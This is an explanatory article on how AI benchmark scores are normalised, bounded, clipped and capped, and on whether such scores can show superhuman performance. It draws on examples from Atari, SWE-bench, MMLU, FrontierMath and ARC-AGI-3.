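# Bounded and normalised scores for AI capability, and whether they can show superhuman performance

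## How raw results become scores between zero and one

A normalised score is a raw test result rescaled so that a chosen low value becomes 0 and a chosen reference value becomes 1, or 100%. Researchers who measure AI use normalised scores because raw results come in different units, such as the share of correct answers, running time in milliseconds or points in a game, so averaging them directly makes no sense. Rescaling puts the results on a common scale, but someone has to choose which values count as 0 and 1, and much of what people conclude from a chart of AI progress depends on that choice.

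### The formula

The usual rule is one line of arithmetic:

normalised score = (result − floor) / (reference point − floor)

The raw result is what the system achieved, in the task's own units. The floor is the raw result that becomes 0, often the result of random play or guessing, and the reference point is the raw result that becomes 1. The score is the system's raw result minus the floor, divided by the reference point minus the floor. When lower results are better, as with running time, evaluators first convert them so that higher numbers mean better performance.

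BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, normalises scores as (raw − low) / (high − low), according to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Work on game-playing systems uses the same formula, with random play as the low score and a human player's result as the high score, and calls the result the "human-normalised score". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard reading, in which 1 is human level, anything above 1 suggests superhuman ability, a value near 0 is no better than random play, and a negative value is worse than random. "Superhuman" means better than a particular human baseline on a particular task, so every use of the word should specify both. The baseline is the measured result of specific people under specific conditions,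 and a system can be superhuman against one group of people but not another.

The choice of floor affects the normalised score a good deal. On a test with two possible answers per question, random guessing gets half of them right, so *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) puts the proper floor for a balanced two-way test at 50%. A system that answers 75% of the questions correctly then has a normalised score of 50%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. On a four-way test, where guessing earns 25%, the same 75% becomes 67%.

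Some evaluators set the floor well above guessing. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used the bottom-quartile human contestant for a set of programming contests and the median submission for a set of machine-learning competitions. A system that scores below such a floor gets a negative score unless the evaluators record it as 0, as Dong, Zhan and Hu did.

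### Four reference points and a worked example

The choice of which result scores one matters more than the choice of which scores zero. Four reference points for a score of one are common: an average human, the best human, the best result any person or machine has achieved, and the best possible result.

"Human level" can mean the level of an average human or that of the best one, and the distance between the two can be very large. In Dong and colleagues' data from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 contests in which entrants write programs for hard optimisation problems, nearly half of the AI runs beat the median human contestant. When the researchers instead set the pass mark at the level of the contest winner, 73% of the models released after 2025 failed every contest, as did 89% of the earlier ones.

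In *Apodex Discovery*, a framework for testing AI on open scientific and engineering problems, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set 0 at what a random guess or a default recipe would achieve, and 1 at the strongest recorded solution or an equivalent known to be attainable. They fix both values when they build each task. A later system can beat the record, and a score of 1 then means only that a system matched what was known when the task was written.

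The theoretical optimum does not move in this way, but for most tasks nobody knows it. Computing speed is a partial exception. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write small programs for graphics chips, derives a limit on running time from the hardware. A program cannot finish until the chip has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so the limit is the time taken by the slower of the two. This limit is still an estimate, because the calculation considers the size of the data but ignores the values in it. A program that exploits some regularity in those values might in principle run faster.

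An invented game shows what the choice does. Random play earns 20 points, and an AI system earns 80.

| Reference point | Raw result at the reference point | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 60 | 60 / 40 | 150% |
| Best human | 100 | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Best known result | 120 | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Theoretical optimum | 220 | 60 / 200 | 30% |

The system's performance in the game is the same in every row, but it counts as superhuman only when the baseline is the average human rather than the best human. The 30% in the last row is better than it looks, because on that scale the average human would score 20% and the best human 40%. The scale also changes the size of improvements. Ten more points in the game would add 25 percentage points to the score in the top row and 5 to the score in the bottom row.

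### Bounded, clipped and asymptotic scores

The formula allows scores above 1, such as the 150% in the table, and real data contain many of them. Across five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues re-scored, between 4% and 71% of runs beat the reference point. Whether a normalised score has a maximum depends on the task. If the most anyone can earn in the invented game is 220 points, the score cannot exceed 500% with the average human as the reference point, or 250% with the best human. If the game had no maximum, neither score would have one. The maximum is exactly 100% only if the reference point is the best possible result or someone has capped the score there.

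A bounded metric cannot exceed some fixed value, whatever system is measured. Scores are bounded in different ways, which are easy to confuse on a chart because they all produce a line that flattens near the top.

Some scores are bounded by construction. For example, the share of questions answered correctly cannot exceed 100%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* points out that limitations in a dataset can keep even the best possible model below that maximum.

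Other scores are bounded because the evaluators clipped them, recording every result above a chosen value as that value. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well language-model agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, clips the ordinary normalised score to the range from −1 to 1. An agent that far exceeds the reference point therefore gets the same score of 1 as an agent that only matches it. A secondary measure on the same benchmark has no such limit and can exceed 100%. The practice is older in game-playing research. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, uses a human-normalised score clipped to between 0 and 1.

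Clipping limits how much a single task can affect the average. Without it, one task can dominate when the reference point is barely above the floor, because the denominator is then tiny. Dong and colleagues found a task on which the human expert had made a program only 1.001 times as fast as before; without clipping, that task would have made up a third of the total score. They clipped at 3 instead of 1, which still limits this effect but leaves room for scores above the expert's. The extra range helped distinguish models on ALE-Bench, where a score capped at the median human could not statistically separate the top ten, while the score that ran up to 3 split them into three groups.

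An asymptotic metric has a top value that systems can approach ever more closely without reaching it. The score in *SOL-ExecBench* shows how a curve of this general kind works:

score = (baseline − limit) / ((running time − limit) + (baseline − limit))

Here the baseline is the running time of an existing program, and the limit is the shortest time the hardware allows. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and the baseline is 100. A new program that also takes 100 milliseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 55 scores 0.91. Slower programs score 0.25 at 200 milliseconds and 0.05 at 1,000, so scores approach 0 but never reach it. A program that ran exactly at the limit would score 1, though heat and power restrictions on a real chip may make that impossible. If a program appears to run faster than the limit, the benchmark's operators treat it as a sign that the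 limit is wrong or that the program cheated.

Evaluators use an S-shaped curve when they want the top score to be unreachable by definition. *JANUS* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out research on their own, follows an earlier benchmark in using the theoretical maximum to score quantities that have a finite one, and an S-shaped curve for those that don't. The textbook version of the curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns a raw value of 2 into 0.88, 4 into 0.98 and 6 into 0.998, so at high raw values, equal increases raise the score by less and less. Anyone who knows the curve and has enough decimal places can work back from the score to the raw value. With a clipped score, this is impossible for results above the cut, because they all get the same number.

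### What a gap between two scores means

Evaluators can also change the formula. For quantities such as speed, Dong and colleagues prefer a version with logarithms, log(result / floor) / log(reference point / floor). Suppose the floor is the original speed of a program and a human expert doubled it. An AI system that makes the program four times as fast scores 3 with the ordinary formula and 2 with the logarithmic one. A system that makes it eight times as fast scores 7 and 3. Switching formulas is an order-preserving rescaling, which keeps every ranking but may change the size of every gap. Here the gap between the two systems is 4 on the ordinary scale and 1 on the logarithmic scale.

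Whether a gap between two scores is meaningful depends on the type of scale. Most people still use the classification from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* defined each type by the changes of unit that preserve the information in its scores.

An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10. Any rescaling that keeps the order is allowed.

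On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first number is no longer twice the second. Values on an interval scale can be multiplied by a positive number and have a constant added, but nonlinear transformations are not allowed because they don't keep equal differences equal.

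A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and remains so in pounds or ounces.

The normalisation formula multiplies and shifts raw scores, as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. It therefore preserves the relative size of gaps within a single task, if those gaps were meaningful in the raw scores. It does not supply a true zero, so a score of 150% does not mean "one and a half times as good". If the floor of the invented game moved from 20 to 0, the 150% would become 133%, even though nobody played differently.

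A system that gets twenty answers right does not necessarily have twice the ability of one that gets ten, and going from ten to fifteen may not take as much added ability as going from fifteen to twenty. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he warned that averages calculated on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal in size. Summaries of AI capability are very often averages of this kind. Saying that progress is speeding up involves comparing gaps between scores, which requires at least an interval scale, and saying that ability doubles every so many months requires a ratio scale.

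### Intelligence explosion and singularity

Two ideas about growth, the intelligence explosion and the singularity, depend on the same measurements. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, keeps this term for a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond human level, and reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially but is still finite on every date. If the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into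 four years, and the quantity reaches a singularity. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in this strict sense. An explosion is a weaker claim, since growth could level off far above human level, and Hutter considers whether one could happen even if intelligence has a maximum.

Two questions remain about scores with a fixed maximum. The first is whether they can show that a system performs better than humans, and which humans. The second is what a plateau or steep rise in such a score implies about the growth of the ability it is meant to measure.

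## When a bounded score can show performance above human level

A score with a fixed maximum can show that a system outperforms people if the human baseline is below the maximum and the test is precise enough to distinguish systems that score between the two. Headroom is the gap between the human baseline and the maximum. If specialists answer 70% of the questions on an exam correctly, the exam has 30 percentage points of headroom, and a system that answers 85% correctly has outperformed those specialists.

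A bounded scale can leave room for systems far beyond human level. Take a raw result with a true zero, such as the number of sums solved per minute, and convert it with this formula:

score = result / (result + human result)

A system that matches the human result scores 0.5. One that is ten times better scores 10/11, or 0.909, and one that is a hundred times better scores 100/101, or 0.990. No system can reach 1, and the upper half of the scale lies above human level.

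Like the S-shaped curve, this scale compresses differences near the top. Going from 100 to 1,000 times better than the human baseline adds only 0.009 to the score. A score rounded to 0.99 could therefore belong to a system anywhere from about 66 to 199 times better than the baseline.

Here evaluators can always go back to the raw count of sums per minute, which has no fixed maximum. On an ordinary exam they have only the share of correct answers, which may fail to show superhuman ability because people already perform perfectly, the questions are too easy, or the answer key is wrong.

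### Optimal play and superhuman play

An adult who has practised tic-tac-toe a little can play without ever losing, and no machine can do better against a competent opponent. If perfect play scores 1, the person and the best possible program both score 1, so the score can't show performance above human level in this game.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, distinguished several levels of ability that the phrase "better than human" runs together. His ladder appears in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page from an online encyclopedia. Its upper rungs are:

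| Rung | Meaning | Example on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Par-human | Wins some contests against people and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance | Chess programs around 2016 |
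| Strongly superhuman | Performs orders of magnitude better, or wins in ways that people do not understand | Speed of arithmetic |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers programs in 2007 |

Every level except the last, "optimal", compares the system with people. "Optimal" compares it with the limits of the task, so an optimal system need not be superhuman. In tic-tac-toe, for example, an optimal program is only par-human. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient. Arbital describes one that plays far better than human masters but still occasionally makes a move that a master can see is wrong.

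No single score places a system on all these rungs. Evaluators would have to compare the system's results with and without human advice to establish efficiency, and they would have to know the best possible result to rule out strongly superhuman performance. When people and machines both get full marks on an exam, people may have reached the limit of the task, as in tic-tac-toe, or only the limit of what the exam can measure.

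### Easy questions and saturation

Suppose an exam has 500 questions, and one system gets 0.1% of questions like these wrong while another gets 0.01% wrong, a tenfold difference in error rate. The chance of answering all 500 correctly is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, for the first system and about 95% for the second. The most likely result is 100% for both, so a single run gives little evidence of which system is more reliable.

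If skilled people score 95% on the exam, a perfect score is good evidence that either system outperforms them, though it can't show by how much. If the people also get only 0.1% of questions wrong, 500 questions are too few to show even that the second system is better than they are. On 50,000 questions, evaluators would expect about 50 errors from the people and 5 from the system, which is a clear difference. Repeating the same 500 questions helps less than adding new ones, because a system may make the same mistake each time.

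In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often tests become saturated. They call a test saturated when the leading models' scores differ by no more than chance could explain and are close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the test stagnated. On LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, five leading models scored around 79%, within about one point of each other, which suggests that they had stalled rather than completed the task.

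This definition of saturation concerns whether a test still works as a measuring instrument, and it doesn't refer to human performance. Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models that have all reached human level may still differ measurably from one another. For example, if people score 70% on a large exam and three systems score 80%, 88% and 95%, the exam still ranks the systems clearly even though all three have passed human level.

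To measure saturation, the researchers divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. They convert this ratio, R, into an index between 0 and 1 using the formula exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that chance could easily account for the gap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

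In the study, 29 of the 60 text-based benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

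The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had about 22 questions. With the usual formula, its standard error would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which falls in their "low" category, even though a one-point gap would still not meet the usual statistical standard for separating two models. When the researchers switched to the usual formula as a check, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks kept their category, out of five, so the ranking is more reliable than the count. The study also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard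 error.

The obvious remedy for saturation is to write harder questions. In the model Esposito and Zhang (2026) present in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, so as systems improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones. Only a few experts can write those, and the cost of each new question rises at an increasing rate, though Esposito and Zhang assume this rising cost rather than measure it. Even with enough money, the remedy may fail once systems are better than the experts, because the experts may no longer know the right answers.

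### Errors in the answer key

A system loses marks when it correctly answers a question that the people who wrote the answer key got wrong. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A person who makes some of the same mistakes as the key's writers can score higher.

Errors are common in well-known tests. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording as well as wrong answers. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. Llama 3.1 405B had scored 57% in that subject and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% and tied for first when tested only on the questions without errors.

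ImageNet, a long-standing test of image recognition, has a similar problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the original labels in its validation set are wrong. The paper also describes an earlier exercise in which annotators looked again at difficult pictures where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Scoring against the annotators' first labels would have marked all those answers wrong.

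Tests that experts designed to be very hard tend to have higher rates of faulty questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers advanced topics in many fields. They confirmed 668 as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The faults ranged from incorrect answers to missing assumptions and garbled notation. After the revision, eight leading models scored an average of 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

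The people who build a test can badly underestimate its errors. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, it estimated that 7% were faulty (Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In 2026 it reviewed the collection again with the help of AI, then corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

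In programming tests, the key is usually a set of automated checks that a program must pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software faults for AI systems to repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working programs.

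The auditors chose difficult tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of all 500, so a system that failed those and solved everything else would score 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Much of the remaining gap was due to the faulty tasks, but the slow rise could easily look like AI progress slowing down. Some models did pass tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, so a score above 84% could reflect memory more than skill.

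Errors in a test can also raise scores. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the best score at the time as 80.3%. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had checks so limited that an incomplete repair could pass.

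Strong models can help to find such errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. For each question they fitted two curves. In the first, a model's chance of agreeing with the answer key rises towards certainty as its ability increases, and in the second it falls towards zero. If the second curve fits better, more able models tend to disagree with the key, so the question is suspect. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% had a wrong answer in the key. However, AI models judged which answers were wrong, so the check would miss a mistake that all strong models share.

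The error rates in these audits include only faults that the reviewers could recognise. If a system gives a better answer than the key but the reviewers cannot see why it is better, they leave the key unchanged.

### Can people measure what they cannot judge?

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that this problem is general. He uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the best people, and asks the reader to imagine testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. This method would have worked for decades but failed by the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Researchers instead had the programs play each other, so they could compare results without anyone judging the moves. Manheim worries that most tasks have no equivalent of winning.

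His most troubling examples come from medicine. Suppose a system detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. An answer key written by doctors would count this as a false alarm, so the improvement would lower the system's score. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, that would show the system was right, but only if someone goes back and checks. Treatment advice is even harder to check, because doctors will reject a drug they believe to be harmful, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

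Manheim is right about tests in which expert opinion is the only standard, but his examples are easier to test if the standard is the eventual outcome. Following up the patients would measure the cancer detector properly, though it would take a long time. A controlled trial could compare a system's treatments with those of doctors. The doctors would not need to understand the system's reasoning, but they would need enough confidence in its treatments to allow the trial, which may be the real obstacle. The difficulty is milder for self-driving cars. Accident counts can establish that a car is safer than human drivers, but as Manheim notes, we can't learn whether it could drive safely at much higher speeds if it always keeps to the speed limit.

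He makes an exception for mathematics, because people can check a proof that they could not have found. Many tasks have this property to some degree. Factoring a very large number is hard, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. For such tasks the examiner does not need to know the answer in advance, so the argument about answer keys does not apply.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test of this kind. It consists of 68 conjectures that were all unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The human baseline was 0% at the start, so even a low score would exceed it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, a score of 3%.

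People still had to state the conjectures correctly in Lean, and a mistake there could make a problem trivial. More importantly, few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a mechanical check this good, so the exception covers only part of what people want to know about AI. It does show that the limit Manheim describes comes from how people grade a task, not from having a fixed maximum score.

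*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a middle course between full answer keys and mechanical checks, using experts who cannot say which answer is right but can say that a particular one is wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might rule out one diagnosis in a case that also involves other fields. In a simple version with four options per question, an expert rejects one of the three wrong options at random. A system's wrong answers will then match the rejected option a third of the time, and its correct answers never will. If 10% of all its answers match, its error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70%. The experts can make this estimate without solving any of the questions, but their rejections must be correct. If a scan shows a tumour that no doctor can see, they might confidently reject the right answer.

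### Cost and time

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. By October 29, 2026, AI systems and people had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, some in attempts outside those limits. Epoch AI lists these solutions but doesn't count them towards any model's score. The same system could therefore get a very different result with more money, and it is unclear which result to use when judging whether it is superhuman.

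Measuring speed can leave room for a score above human level where measuring accuracy alone does not. Given enough time, a careful person can get a page of sums completely right, so a computer cannot beat them on accuracy. But a computer can do arithmetic billions of times faster, which is Arbital's example of strongly superhuman ability. Similarly, a tic-tac-toe program can play far more games per second than a person, even if it plays each game no better. Whether the program counts as superhuman depends on whether the task is to play one game well or to play many games.

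Counting cost can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a system solves 90% of a set of engineering problems at $2,000 per attempt, while specialists solve 80% at $500 per attempt. The system solves a larger share, but only 0.45 problems per $1,000 spent, compared with 1.6 for the specialists. If its price falls to $200 per attempt, it solves 4.5 problems per $1,000 and is ahead on both measures, even though its answers haven't changed. The original comparison of quality was also slightly unfair to the specialists, who might have solved more than 90% with $2,000 worth of time per problem.

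How much price and speed matter depends on the purpose. An open conjecture has to be proved only once, and then everyone can use the proof, so a high price does little to diminish the achievement. But price and speed matter a great deal to a hospital that needs thousands of scans read every week. Someone who calls a system superhuman should therefore also say how much money and time the system and the people it was compared with were allowed to use.

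## Human performance as the reference

Most readers want human level as the reference point because they can then understand what 100% means without a technical background. The human-normalised scores used in game-playing research rise above 100% when a system outperforms the people it is compared with. Other scores are capped at human level, so a system that only matches people gets the same score as one that far outperforms them. Both kinds of score also depend on which people are chosen for the comparison, and evaluators have used people ranging from first-time players to world-record holders.

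### Atari games

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared game-playing systems on several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The usual human reference scores come from a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, which gives a professional player's average score in each game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses those figures.

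In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Random play earns 1.7 points on average and the professional earned 30.5, so the formula becomes:

human-normalised score = (points − 1.7) / 28.8

The maximum score in Breakout is 864 points, because the game has two walls worth 432 points each. Expert players have reached it, so the human world record is also the highest possible score. With that record as the reference point, the normalised score is (points − 1.7) / 862.3.

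Lu and colleagues trained four recent systems on Breakout, giving each about two hours' worth of practice, and averaged the points from 20 games. The table shows the results on both scales.

| Player | Points | Score with the professional as 100% | Score with the world record as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | 8.6 | 24% | 0.8% |
| TWISTER | 18.1 | 57% | 1.9% |
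| Professional player | 30.5 | 100% | 3.3% |
| STORM | 36.9 | 122% | 4.1% |
| Simulus | 161.5 | 555% | 19% |
| World record | 864 | 2,994% | 100% |

Simulus's score is more than five times as far above random play as the professional's, but less than a fifth of the way from random play to the record. The record is a perfect game, so nothing can score more than 100% on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

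Even a claim that a system has passed the professional may not be reproduced when the system is retrained. The TWISTER paper reports an average of 35.0 points, which is 116%, but Lu and colleagues got 57% when they retrained the system. They trained each system only once, and results vary a lot between runs.

### World records

The professional's scores were a weak basis for the word "superhuman". Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call them a beginner's baseline and compare them with the human world records for 58 Atari games. On the usual scale, where the professional's score is 100%, the records had a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the strongest game-playing systems of the time, had a median of 200%. When Toromanoff and colleagues set 100% at the world record instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the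 record in only two games.

Playing conditions also mattered. Researchers usually stopped each game after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. Atari games also respond identically every time, so Rainbow could benefit from memorising a good sequence of moves. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter rules, including random repeats of some of its actions, and its median fell to 2.6%. When they also removed the time limit, the median was 2.8% and Rainbow beat three records.

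These figures describe the systems of 2019. A year later, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set, and in 2023 a system called LBC exceeded the world record in 24 games. The scale has no cut-off at 100%, so the same formula could measure all of this progress.

When scores have no upper limit, one game can dominate an average over many, which is the problem that clipping is meant to solve. In some Atari games a good player never loses, so points accumulate for as long as the game runs. A system that survives for 30 minutes gets about six times as many points as one stopped after five. Suppose a system scores 3% of the world record in 57 games and 10,000% in one endless game. Its mean is 175%, which suggests that it generally beats the record holders. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore cap endless games at 200% of the record when they calculate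 the mean, which would be 6.4% here. A capped score of 200% still shows that the system beat the record in that game.

### Charts that put people at zero

Some popular charts of AI progress, including one from the website Our World in Data, set human performance at 0 and the first AI result on each test at −100. The formula is:

chart value = 100 × (result − human result) / (human result − first AI result)

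This is the usual normalised score as a percentage, minus 100, with the first AI result as the floor. When a line rises above zero, AI has overtaken the people in the comparison, and the line can keep rising until AI reaches the test's maximum score.

The height of the line above zero is harder to interpret, because it depends on how badly the first AI system did. If people score 90% on an exam and the first AI system scored 50%, a later system that scores 95% appears at +12.5, and a perfect score would appear at +25. If researchers had introduced the same exam a few years later, when the first system to take it scored 80%, the 95% would appear at +50 and a perfect score at +100. The slope would also change, since going from 80% to 90% raises the line by 25 points in the first case and by 100 in the second. Newer tests often start with stronger systems, so their lines can look steeper even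 if the underlying improvement is no faster.

### How ARC-AGI-3 stops at human level

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the players, human or AI, what the goal is or how the game works, so they have to find out by trying things. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes. An action is a move or click within the game, so thinking between actions does not count.

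The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this formula for each level:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

"Human actions" is the human baseline for the level, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A system that does not complete the level scores 0.

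The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 and the fifth for 5/15. The game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A system that fails only the fifth level can therefore score at most 10/15, or 67%, however well it played the other four. The final result is the unweighted average over all games.

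The paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. The text puts it at 115%, but the formula applies the cap before squaring, which makes the maximum 1.15², or 132%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum at 115%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), by an entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, applies the cap after squaring, which gives the same maximum. The table uses that version for a level with a human baseline of 20 actions.

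| AI actions | Human actions / AI actions | Ratio squared | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 400% | 115% |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000% | 115% |

Suppose two systems complete every level of every game. One always uses exactly as many actions as the human baseline, so it scores 100% on each level and overall. The other uses a tenth as many and scores 115% on each level, but each game's score is capped at 100%, so its overall score is also 100%.

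A system can even get 100% while playing worse than the human baseline on the hardest level. Suppose it reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. These contribute 10 × 1.15 = 11.5 of the 15 points it needs, so it needs 3.5 more from the fifth level. That level has a weight of 5, so a level score of 0.7 is enough, which takes about 1.2 times the human number of actions. Under the formula printed in the paper, 1.7 times would be enough.

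Real games in the test have at least six levels, which gives a system more room to offset a slow level with faster ones. In one public game with ten levels, a system at the cap on the first nine could take 1.75 times as many actions as people on the last one and still score 100%, even under the current rules. ARC Prize's description of 100% as human efficiency or better on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

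### Why the designers capped it

The designers capped the level scores to stop one extreme result from dominating the average. Their example is a level that takes people 20 actions but that an AI system completes in 2 by exploiting a flaw in the game. The limit on each game's score stops speed on easy levels from partly making up for failing the hardest one. Without it, a system that reached the cap on four of five levels and never finished the last would score 77% instead of 67%.

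ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that the limit for a level rose from 100% to 115% on April 14, 2026, and that the human baseline changed from the second-best player to the median player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. Some people had beaten the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level, but a poor result on one level kept their total below 100%. The new limit lets a good result on one level compensate for a bad one in the same game. The old baseline also depended too much on luck, since a player who guessed right early on could set a standard that skill alone could not match. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

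momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these rules guarantee high scores for people, punish anything below human level and make superhuman performance impossible to measure. momom2 concludes that the test comes close to a yes-or-no question about whether a system matches the best human.

The point about superhuman performance is correct, as the two systems above show, but the rest of the argument is overstated. The baseline is now the median of the players who completed a level, which is well below the best human performance. A system that needs 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline scores 44%, so the score can still distinguish between systems that are less efficient than people, although squaring makes it fall quickly as the number of actions rises.

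The designers could also reply that they never set out to measure superhuman performance. They say the series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which they define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of that gap can reasonably stop when the gap closes. The cap is a problem only if someone reads a plateau at 100% as a sign that AI has stopped improving.

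### ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026

AI systems went from near zero to the top of this scale in eight months. At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the next two models.

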